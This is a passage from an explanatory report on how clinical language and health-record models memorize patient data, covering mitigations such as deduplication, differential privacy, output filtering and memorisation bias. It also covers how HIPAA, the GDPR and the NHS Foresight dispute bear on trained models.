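Li and colleagues saved the medical model after each pass through the data. Copying had increased substantially by the third or fourth pass, while the model was still getting better at predicting new records. The model performed best after the seventh pass, when it copied in 7.5% of cases when given a 100-token prompt. By the tenth, it copied in 11.6% of cases and diagnosed less accurately.

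Too much training therefore made the problem worse but didn't cause all of it. If the Stanford and MIT group had stopped after one pass, their model would probably still have copied something.

Another experiment in the study suggests that memorized text can survive later training. Meditron, a medical language model, had memorized passages from clinical guidelines, and it still reproduced most of them after further training to answer exam questions. With 500-token prompts, 87% of the passages that either version reproduced were reproduced by both. The experiment did not involve patient notes or safety training, but it is a reason not to assume that further training will erase a patient's record.

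### Why notes might leak more than codes

The models trained on notes differ from the coded-record models in many ways at once. The Imperial College model is the best comparison because its developers published the details:

| | Imperial College | Stanford and MIT | Yale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | De-identified codes | Notes with names | Notes and test results with names |
| Patients | 228,508 | 26,948 | 10,000 |
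| Parameters | 49.5 million | 9 billion | 8 billion, mostly unchanged in training |
| Passes through the data | Hundreds | 3 | About 7 |

Codes alone do not prevent memorization, as Stibbe and colleagues showed with a deliberately overtrained model. Model size, the amount of data or the training method must also matter.

Patients' names may be one reason the model memorized their notes. The notes in the Stanford and MIT audit began with the appointment details, so the model was trained to predict a patient's history from that patient's name and visit date. This explanation is plausible because *Unmasking the Secret Code* reports that the text around a secret greatly affects whether a model memorizes it. But models can also copy notes without names. Li and colleagues also tested Me-LLaMA, a medical model trained on de-identified notes from Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital that supplied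 EHRMamba2's data. Given 50 tokens of a note, Me-LLaMA copied a run of 30 tokens in 15.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the general model it was based on, though some of the copied text was probably from templates. Names may therefore matter more for finding a particular patient's text than for memorizing it.

Repetition is another possible explanation, but it can't easily account for the whole difference. A sentence that a doctor copied into six notes would appear 18 times over three passes through the data. The Imperial College model was trained on every record hundreds of times and retained very little. In the Stanford and MIT audit, only 37.5% of the passages that the model reproduced and that were both revealing and unique to one patient appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. The model had apparently memorized the rest after training on them three times. But that count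 includes only exact repeats, and slightly edited copies may have contributed to the memorization.

The size of the model relative to its data looks like a more promising explanation. The Stanford and MIT model had about nine parameters for every token of notes, while the Imperial College model probably had fewer than one for every token of codes. Li and colleagues found that the largest version of Meditron, with 70 billion parameters, copied clinical guidelines about twice as often as the version with seven billion. The note models had also learned English and a good deal of medicine before they were trained on any patient's notes, which may have helped them store the details.

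Some of the difference may come from the measurements. Thirty tokens of prose is a sentence or two, but 30 codes can cover several visits. The EHRMamba2 audit counted a diagnosis only if it appeared in more than 30% of the continuations, whereas the Stanford and MIT audit required only one mention.

Earlier work reviewed in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) suggests that several of these factors matter, including how often personal data appear, the task and the size of the model. No published experiment appears to have separated them for health records. Researchers could run one with data from the Boston hospital, where both codes and notes are available for patients. They could train models of the same size on each and run the same tests on training and held-out patients. To measure the effect of names, they could then add invented ones to the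 notes, as Lehman and colleagues did. To measure the effect of repetition, they could remove duplicated text with the software that Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) describe in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*. The software shortened the charts of 1,000 Stanford patients by 47.3%. Cahoon and colleagues tested whether models could still extract information and predict outcomes from the shorter notes, but did not measure memorization.

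## Reducing memorization and limiting its harm

Removing duplicated text is also a sensible first step when a model fails a test, because it takes little effort. Tonekaboni and colleagues suggest other remedies, including retraining and adding safety layers after training, but they tried none of them on EHRMamba2. The evidence for these remedies comes from other models, many of them not medical. Some remedies reduce what a model stores, while others only make the stored information harder to extract.

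### Removing duplicated records

Deduplication software searches the training data for repeated passages and keeps one copy of each. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reported ten times less memorization in models trained on deduplicated web text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* later found that deduplication helped with passages repeated up to about 100 times in the original data, but not with those repeated more often, perhaps because the software missed near-copies.

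Near-copies are likely to be a serious problem in doctors' notes. A common deduplication method deletes any run of 50 or more tokens that appears twice. Shilov and colleagues found that changing four evenly spaced tokens in each copy of a 100-token passage evaded this method, and the model still memorized the passage almost as well as it did from exact copies. Doctors make this kind of change when they copy an old note and update the dates and doses.

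With coded records, a developer should remove whole duplicate records, such as those of a patient who has two hospital numbers, but keep repeated codes within a trajectory. For example, the model learns that diabetes persists by seeing its code at every visit. Deduplication should mainly improve the results of T1 and T4, and it can't help a patient whose rare diagnosis appears only once.

### Training for fewer passes

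A model can memorize a record on each pass through the data, so fewer passes should also improve T1 and T4, and they save computing time. How much performance the model loses depends on how much it is still learning when training stops.

In the canary test by Stibbe and colleagues, the early stage came after roughly 27 training passes and the best stage after roughly 500, judging by the batch size. Stopping at the early stage would have avoided about three-quarters of the measured memorization, but the model had by then made only half of its total improvement in predicting held-out records. That is a large loss in predictive performance for avoiding such a weak effect.

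For the overtrained note model that Ronaghi and colleagues audited, stopping after the first pass would probably have improved both privacy and accuracy.

### Retraining without flagged records

A developer can also delete the records of the most exposed patients and train a new model, though this requires another full training run. The new model can't have memorized those records, so anything it still predicts about these patients in T2 is inference.

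Deleting some records can expose others. Suppose three patients have the same rare metabolic disease and similar histories, and the developer deletes two of their records because an attack identified them. The third patient now resembles nobody else in the data, so the model may predict that record only by storing it. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this effect on ordinary photographs in 2022. When they removed the images most exposed to a membership attack and retrained the model, some previously safe images became exposed. It is unclear how strong the effect would be in health records, so a developer should rerun the tests on the remaining patients after each deletion.

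The new model may also be worse for future patients with the same disease, because it was trained on one case instead of three. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that when many kinds of case are rare, a model has to memorize some unusual examples to reach its best accuracy.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model, so a developer doesn't have to know in advance which patients are at risk. The usual method works on gradients. A record's gradient is a list of the changes to the model's parameters that would most quickly lower the penalty on that record. At each training step, the method does the following:

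1. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each record in the batch separately.
2. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit $C$, shrink it to length $C$. This is clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise to the total.
4. Divide by the number of records in the batch, $b$, and use the result to update the model.

As a formula, the update is

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_{i} g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right),$$

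where $\lVert g_i \rVert$ is the length of the gradient and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. Suppose that $C$ and $\sigma$ are both 1. If a patient with a rare disease has a gradient of length 5, clipping shrinks it to a fifth. If 1,000 patients each push one parameter up by 0.02, their combined push is 20, and noise of about 1 hardly matters. A single patient can push the parameter by at most 1, which the noise easily hides. The model therefore still learns what many patients have in common.

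#### What epsilon means

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, give the standard definition. A training method $M$ is differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results $O$,

$$P[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) gives stronger protection. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails, and developers often set it to about one divided by the number of records.

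Leaving $\delta$ aside, $e^\varepsilon$ is the largest likelihood ratio that a membership attack can reach. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit is about 2.7. If an attacker initially estimates a 10% chance that a patient was in the training data, the attack can't raise that estimate above 23%. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit is almost 3,000, and the estimate could rise to 99.7%. Real attacks usually fall well short of these limits, so a model with a high $\varepsilon$ may still be hard to attack.

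The definition covers one record, but a patient may have several. If a patient contributes four heart recordings and epsilon is 1 for each recording, the limit for the patient is $e^4$, or about 55. A developer can avoid this by treating all of a patient's records as one unit. For a model like EHRMamba2, that unit would be the whole trajectory, even if the developer cuts it into pieces for training.

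Differential privacy should improve results on T4 most directly. It should also reduce the memorized part of what T1, T2 and T6 detect, but it doesn't prevent ordinary inference, so T2 could still flag a patient whose diagnosis the model can infer from the prompt.

#### What it costs in accuracy

In TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), Georg Kaissis describes differential privacy as small modifications to the training data that do not affect the model's calculations. The usual method instead changes the training updates and can make the model much less accurate.

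Three recent studies measured the loss on health data. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) had models assign diagnosis codes to notes. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices* (2026) had them find abnormal heart recordings, and *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) had them classify medical images:

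| Task | Measure | Without differential privacy | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis codes from notes | F1 | 0.52 | 0.26 (epsilon 2) |
| Abnormal heart recordings | AUROC | 0.741 | 0.610 (epsilon 1) |
| Medical images, after pretraining on ordinary photographs | AUROC | 0.888 | 0.745 (epsilon 1) |
| Medical images, after pretraining on medical images | AUROC | 0.900 | 0.839 (epsilon 0.7) |

The last two rows suggest that a model's starting point matters a great deal. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) found the same for chest X-rays. On one collection, with epsilon limited to at most 1, the AUROC of a model trained from scratch fell from 0.765 to 0.518, which is close to guessing. A model already trained on images of the same kind reached 0.835 under the same limit. But the privacy guarantee doesn't cover the patients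 in the earlier training data, so for that stage the developer needs data that pose little privacy risk.

The loss can also be small. In *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025), differential privacy lowered the AUROC only from 0.898 to 0.896. According to the study, however, a single measure can hide the drawbacks. Training also took 4.1 times as long, because the software had to compute and clip a gradient for every record.

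None of these models generates coded records, so the size of the tradeoff for a model like EHRMamba2 is unknown. Its developers could measure it by retraining the model on the same public data.

#### Does it serve small groups worst?

Clipping most affects records with large gradients, which often belong to unusual patients, and noise can hide a pattern that only a few patients share. The steps that protect these patients can therefore stop the model from learning about their diseases.

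*Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, 2020), which also had Ghassemi as senior author, made the loss of accuracy from differential privacy an important concern in medical AI. With an epsilon of about 3.5, the AUROC of a simple model for predicting death in intensive care fell from 0.82 to 0.60. For chest X-rays, the average AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.49, and the losses were generally worst for tasks with few positive cases. Black patients' records also became less useful for predictions about other Black patients. Standard comparisons of accuracy between groups did not show this, probably because accuracy had fallen so far for everyone.

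The size of those losses is now mainly of historical interest. The X-ray model dropped to 0.51 even at an epsilon of about 174,000, which guarantees almost no privacy, so the training setup was probably part of the problem. On the same X-ray collection, the 2026 study of pretraining reached 0.737 with an epsilon of at most 1. But a better average doesn't show that the model works equally well for small groups.

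Groups can also differ in how well the method protects their privacy. Yang and colleagues measured an attacker's advantage over guessing for each group, then took the gap between the most and least exposed groups. They found that groups whose records pushed harder on the model during training were more exposed, so they gave each group its own clipping limit. In simplified form, the limit for group $k$ is

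$$C_k = C \cdot \min\!\left(\tau,\ \frac{\lVert \bar{g} \rVert}{\lVert \bar{g}_k \rVert}\right),$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the average gradient of all records, $\bar{g}_k$ is the group's average, and $\tau$ is a cap, normally 2. If a group pushes twice as hard as the average, its limit is halved. If it pushes half as hard, its limit doubles. The method adds noise to these group averages too, since they could reveal something about the patients.

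On images of handwritten digits, with each digit as a group and an epsilon of 10, the gap was 4.9 percentage points with ordinary training, 3.5 with standard differential privacy and 2.9 with the new method. Accuracy was 95.9%, 94.5% and 92.6%, respectively. On Adult, a table of personal data, the gap was 0.42, 0.27 and 0.16 points in the same order, and accuracy stayed at about 85%.

Yang and colleagues did not test the method on health data, where it could have a serious drawback. The groups whose records change the model most during training may be patients with rare diseases, and with stricter clipping the model would learn even less about them. The researchers found that the method did not worsen standard measures of fairness in predictions, but existing unfairness remained. The developer also has to define the groups in advance, so the method could miss an unusual patient who belongs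 to none of the exposed groups.

### Filtering what the model outputs

A filter checks each output before the user sees it. This can improve the results an outsider would get on tests T1, T2 and T6, but the model still contains the information, and anyone who obtains the model itself can remove the filter.

The simplest filter for coded records blocks every sensitive diagnosis. This would stop the leaks that T2 tests for, but a doctor would also lose useful suggestions. A filter that blocks only diagnoses found in the patient's real record would reveal the diagnoses it was meant to hide, because an attacker could see which ones it blocked and conclude that the patient had them.

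For notes, a filter can look for text copied from the training data. But Ronaghi and colleagues point out that a model can also reveal a diagnosis by paraphrasing it or by mentioning symptoms and drugs. In their audit, 28.7% of the copied passages combined text from several of a patient's notes, so a filter that checked one note at a time might miss some of them. A filter would also block harmless text, since about 5% of the copied passages each appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients.

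Li and colleagues found that changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's outputs are, had little effect on how much their models copied, so it is not a substitute for a filter.

If a model outputs embeddings and fails T3, Tonekaboni and colleagues recommend processing the embeddings to remove sensitive information before release. This may also remove information that hospitals need for their predictions. It may not help with T4, since Askari and Golnari found that removing demographic information from X-ray embeddings did not reduce membership leakage.

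### Hiding probabilities and controlling access

T4 requires the model's probability for each code in a patient's record. If the developer returns only generated codes, an attacker has to estimate these probabilities by sampling. A probability of 0.02 would take about 10,000 samples to estimate well, so scoring a record of 1,024 codes could take ten million samples. Withholding the probabilities therefore makes T4 much slower, but it doesn't prevent T1 or T2, which use only generated records. It also deprives doctors of useful information, because a 3% risk of stroke and a 30% risk call for different treatment. Rounding the probabilities would be a reasonable compromise.

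Hiding a model's output probabilities is more effective when the number of requests is limited. The limit also hinders T2, which takes hundreds of continuations per patient. According to TUM, the *Nature* study recommends strictly controlling access to models and checking patient-level risk before release. Logs can reveal many similar prompts about one patient, but they then contain patient data and need protection themselves.

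These measures do not change what the model would reveal to someone with full access, and they make outside audits harder. They also stop working once others have downloaded the model, because nobody can then limit or log what they do with it.

### A harm that needs no attacker

A hospital may use a model on the same patients whose old records helped to train it. Germany's breast screening programme, for example, uses an AI model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it now screens. In September 2026, Knolle and colleagues reported that a model can be biased towards the state of health shown in a patient's old records. They call this memorisation bias.

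A new heart recording usually resembles the same person's earlier ones, so it can trigger what the model memorized about that person. In the paper's example, Alice has three healthy heart recordings in the training data and later has a heart attack. A model trained on her old recordings gives the heart attack a lower probability than a model trained without them, so a doctor could miss it.

#### How 200 models reveal the bias

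Knolle and colleagues used heart recordings, chest X-rays and emergency records from the Boston hospital that supplied EHRMamba2's data, and heart recordings from another hospital's 1.8 million patients. For each dataset, they did the following:

1. Split each returning patient's records into earlier and later ones.
2. Train 200 models, each on the earlier records of a random half of the patients, so that 100 models had trained on any given patient and 100 had not.
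3. Give all 200 models the patient's later records, which none of them had trained on.
4. Test whether the two groups of models made significantly different predictions.

This applies the with-and-without definition of memorization to records the models never saw. As a check, the group also split the models at random and found no significant difference for any record.

For the emergency records, the models had to predict outcomes such as admission to hospital. Knolle and colleagues compared a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, with a neural network and logistic regression, a simple weighted sum:

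| Model | AUROC for new patients | Later records with changed predictions | Largest change in a later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.834 | 2.25% | 16.7 percentage points |
| Neural network | 0.834 | 0.12% | 10.2 percentage points |
| Logistic regression | 0.825 | 0.04% | 1.2 percentage points |

The neural network was as accurate as the random forest but changed its predictions for only about one-eighteenth as many records. For this task, choosing the neural network would reduce the bias with almost no loss of accuracy.

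Most changes were small, but across all the datasets some exceeded 70 percentage points. The bias became weaker and rarer with time, although some predictions still changed more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. The group had kept the version of each model that best predicted unseen patients, a common precaution against overfitting, but this did not prevent the bias.

#### When a patient returns with a new disease

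The group then simulated return visits by patients. If a patient returned with a condition absent from the training records, models that had trained on that patient had significantly lower sensitivity. If the patient's health had not changed, the same models looked better than they should have. A hospital that tests a model mainly on returning patients with unchanged health could therefore overestimate its accuracy.

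The loss of sensitivity applies only to later records on which the group had already detected memorization, so it isn't the average loss for all returning patients. Knolle and colleagues call the number of missed diagnoses modest. They chose where to split the records to include more new diseases, and no doctors reviewed the predictions. The study shows that the bias can cause errors, but not how often it would harm patients in practice. It tested only models that classify records, so the effect on generators like EHRMamba2 is unknown.

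#### Why hospitals can't easily protect these patients

A hospital could have doctors assess past contributors without the model, but de-identification makes it hard to tell who they are. The people who manage the training data could tell hospitals which patients it includes, but this would reveal what de-identification helps to hide. A hospital could instead run a membership attack on its own patients, but that would take a lot of computing, and any contributor the attack missed would remain unprotected. If training data eventually cover almost everyone, excluding contributors would leave hardly any patients on whom doctors could use the model.

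Differential privacy does not require identifying contributors, but the group's results depended on whether it limited the influence of each heart recording or of each patient. With a limit per recording, the bias still affected a substantial share of later recordings, even at an epsilon of 1. With a limit per patient, the group found at most two affected recordings at any setting in one dataset and none in the other.

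This protection worked even with an epsilon of 1,000, which is far too high to guarantee anything useful. The clipping, the noise and the smaller amount of data per patient must have protected patients more than the formal limit requires. To protect patients rather than individual records, the group had kept only each person's latest training record, which cut one dataset from 475,512 recordings to 146,332. The models became less accurate, partly because of this lost data, and Knolle and colleagues expect that better methods could keep more of the data. They also warn that the protection is weaker for a patient who appears in the database twice, or whose relatives have similar records.

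## What health privacy law asks of a trained model

A hospital that has tested its model, and perhaps retrained it, still has to decide what it can lawfully say about patients' privacy. In the United States, what it can say depends mostly on what the hospital did to the records before training. In the European Union, it also depends on what information someone could extract from the trained model.

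### HIPAA's two routes

HIPAA is the main US health privacy law, and its Privacy Rule limits how hospitals and insurers use and share identifiable health information. The limits no longer apply once a hospital has de-identified the information by one of two methods, according to D3Rx's *HIPAA De-Identification Standard (45 CFR 164.514(a)-(b))*.

The first, Safe Harbor, is a checklist of 18 kinds of identifier to remove. Trust Atlas' *De-identification* lists them, including names, most locations smaller than a state, phone and record numbers, full-face photographs and most dates more exact than a year. The last item covers any other unique "number, characteristic, or code". John D. Cook's *HIPAA, Expert Determination, and Safe Harbor* says it is hard to know which characteristics identify someone. Nearly all the patients Loukides and colleagues studied had a unique set of diagnosis codes.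 If such a set counted as an identifying characteristic, almost no hospital could share full diagnoses under Safe Harbor, so hospitals that do share them must be reading the item more narrowly.

Safe Harbor also requires that the hospital have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. HIPAA Certify, a compliance company, gives the example of a dataset that describes a rare disease in a small community.

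The second method is expert determination. The rule, as quoted in John D. Cook's *HIPAA De-identification Expert*, requires a qualified expert to find only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert also documents the methods and results. The Network for Public Health Law (2020) notes that no uniform standard defines "very small", because the risk depends on the data and the setting. Some experts put a time limit on their finding, since risks change.

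### What the two routes mean for a model

Both of the Privacy Rule's de-identification methods apply to patient information, and neither includes a test for a model trained on it. If a hospital trains a model on properly de-identified records, the rule doesn't require the hospital to check what the model memorized.

This argument has some logic. A model trained only on records the hospital could lawfully share can't repeat anything those records don't contain, and reading the records is much easier than extracting them from a model. But the argument depends on how well the records were de-identified, and it fails for a model trained on identifiable notes, like the one Ronaghi and colleagues audited. A hospital that wanted to treat such a model as de-identified would need to examine the model itself.

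An expert could use some of the six tests for that. The prompt ladder is a reasonable way to represent the "other reasonably available information" in the rule, and T6 covers patients whom a recipient might recognise from one rare code. T2 and T4 fit less well because they assume the attacker already knows whose record they are asking about, whereas the expert has to judge whether a recipient could identify a patient. Revealing a known patient's HIV diagnosis is a serious harm that the rule's wording doesn't directly address.

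Any such finding should also have a time limit, because a model that resists today's attacks may not resist next year's.

Safe Harbor's knowledge condition gives hospitals a reason not to test their models. If a hospital runs T6 and finds that the model reproduces the history of one recognisable patient, it arguably now knows that its de-identified data can identify someone and can no longer rely on Safe Harbor for that record, whereas it could have if it had never run the test.

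### Is removing identifiers enough?

The main objection to the checklist is that a detailed medical history can identify someone even without a name. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the development of a generative AI model*, Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute said that the richness that makes health data valuable for AI also makes the data "incredibly hard to anonymise", and that patterns that lead back to individuals can remain.

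Defenders of current practice can cite *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018), which says that de-identification lets researchers use medical data without asking each patient for consent. According to the survey, Safe Harbor also reduces legal risk because the law itself sets the standard. The survey adds that the checklist already removes useful information. For instance, it cuts locations to three-digit postcodes, which limits many social and public health studies. Researchers would lose more under a stricter list. Reports of real re-identification are also scarce, though few people seem to have tried it.

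The defence is fairly strong for coded records that only vetted researchers can read. It is much weaker for a model that anyone can download, because the checklist is the same no matter who receives the data. Expert determination suits models better, since the expert has to consider who will receive it.

### When a model is anonymous under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers any information relating to an identifiable person. National regulators had no common position on whether that includes a trained model, so in September 2024 the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates them. The EDPB answered that December in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*.

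Some models can never be anonymous because their purpose is to provide data about the people they were trained on, such as a model that mimics one person's voice. For all others, regulators have to decide case by case. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if both of these are insignificant for any person in that data:

- the likelihood that someone extracts the person's data directly from the model;
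- the likelihood that someone obtains the data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost and time of an attack, the technology available, and any other information an attacker could get. They must also consider people who were never meant to have access, whereas HIPAA's expert considers an "anticipated recipient".

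The words "any person" set a very high standard. A model that completely exposed a few patients would fail, however good its average result.

The first likelihood also goes beyond what T1 to T6 measure. Tonekaboni and colleagues assumed access only through prompts, whereas the EDPB says an assessment should also consider direct access to the model. A filter on the output may reduce the second likelihood without reducing the first.

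#### What counts as evidence

The EDPB lists evidence that regulators may consider, including steps to limit personal data in training, protection against overfitting, differential privacy and the results of testing the model against attacks such as membership inference. Passing one of these tests is evidence only of resistance to that attack.

Developers should ideally also document who tested the model, how they tested it, and the ratio of training data to parameters. The contrast between the two Imperial College models suggests why that ratio is useful. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

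The opinion doesn't draw the line between memorization and generalization as T5 does. The EDPB notes that personal data obtained from a model may be inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically. A strict regulator could therefore object to a correct guess about a training patient even if the model based it on general patterns. That would be a harsh reading, since the model could make the same guess about someone outside the training data. A comparison with held-out patients would be a good answer to it.

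#### If the model is not anonymous

A model that fails the test can still be legal, but the GDPR applies to it. Whoever holds or uses it needs a legal basis and, for health data, must also meet one of a limited set of exceptions to the general ban on processing. A hospital that adopts another developer's model should check that the developer didn't train it unlawfully. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, even if the training broke the law.

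The definition of personal data has also changed since the opinion. In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name, are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. A company that trains on a hospital's coded records may be able to rely on this if it has no realistic way to identify the patients, but the hospital can't, because it holds the key that links the codes to names.

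### Foresight

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, so the EDPB's opinion does not bind regulators there. Similar questions arose in 2025 over Foresight, a model that researchers at University College London and King's College London trained on National Health Service records. Like EHRMamba2, it learns to predict the next event in a patient's history. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data cover about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. That is only about 175 events per person, but it covers some 600 times as many people as the first EHRMamba's training set did. The data and the model stay inside NHS England's secure computing environment, and only approved researchers can use it.

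#### The objections

The project's announcement, NIHR Biomedical Research Centre at UCLH's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, described the data as records from which personal information "has been stripped away". Within weeks, the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected, mainly about permission. They said they had not known that NHS England was using GP data collected for Covid-19 research to train an AI model. Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that their joint committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

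In a July 2025 complaint, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations*, the campaign group medConfidential says that NHS England replaces details such as names and NHS numbers with a pseudonym but leaves the medical events and their dates intact. If a woman has given birth three times, those three dates are almost certainly unique to her, and anyone who knows them could find the rest of her history. The group also quotes ICO guidance that pseudonymised data are still personal data.

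Only one of its objections concerns memorization, namely that the researchers never assessed how they would prove that a model of several gigabytes contains no personal data. Tests like T1 to T6 would be a first step toward such an assessment, and the secure environment would be a good place to run them because it also holds the training records. The tests would not help settle whether the researchers had permission to use the data.

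#### The official response

NHS England paused the project by early June 2025 while its data protection officer carried out a review. NHS England told Digital Health News that GP representatives had reviewed the agreement behind the research, and that staff check every result before it leaves the secure environment.

In *NHS: Databases* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Baroness Merron listed the reviews of that agreement, all of which took place between June 2020 and November 2022. According to medConfidential, Foresight began in 2023, so those reviews are very unlikely to have examined it. Merron said every project under the agreement also needed approval from an oversight board, including its NHS representative. The complaint says NHS England ended this arrangement in June and sent the pending projects to its own advisory group, which did not support most of them.

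#### Where the project stands

NHS England describes the Foresight project as paused on a page last edited in July 2025. That September, the ICO released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model, according to its disclosure log entry, *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025). The latest account is from medConfidential, which opposes the project. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the group says that nobody has submitted the project for approval and that the investigation report seems not to be public. The researchers have since posted a paper, but it apparently contains no results from the model, because before the pause they had not asked for any to be checked for release.

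### What a hospital could say about EHRMamba2

Suppose a hospital had trained EHRMamba2 on its own records and obtained the MIT group's results.

Under HIPAA, a model's developer could say that it de-identified the training records under Safe Harbor if it had removed the 18 identifiers and knew of no patient whom the remaining information would identify. It could also report that the auditors flagged no patients when prompts contained only a patient's age. It could not say that the model contains no patient information, because the tests don't establish that.

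It also could not say that the risk of identification from the model is very small unless an expert had made that finding. An expert might well make it if the only recipients were researchers who could already read the training records. Before making it for a public download, a careful expert would probably want T2 repeated on held-out patients, T3 repeated with a classifier that works, and a likelihood-ratio attack on individual patients.

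The hospital could not call the model anonymous under the GDPR based on these results. T4 measured only an average, T2 had no comparison group, and nobody tested what an attacker could extract with direct access to the model. The hospital could still include the tests and their results in its documentation for a regulator. In the meantime, it would have to treat the model as personal data. It would need a legal basis for using the model, an exception that permits the use of health data and, most likely, a formal assessment of the risks to patients.
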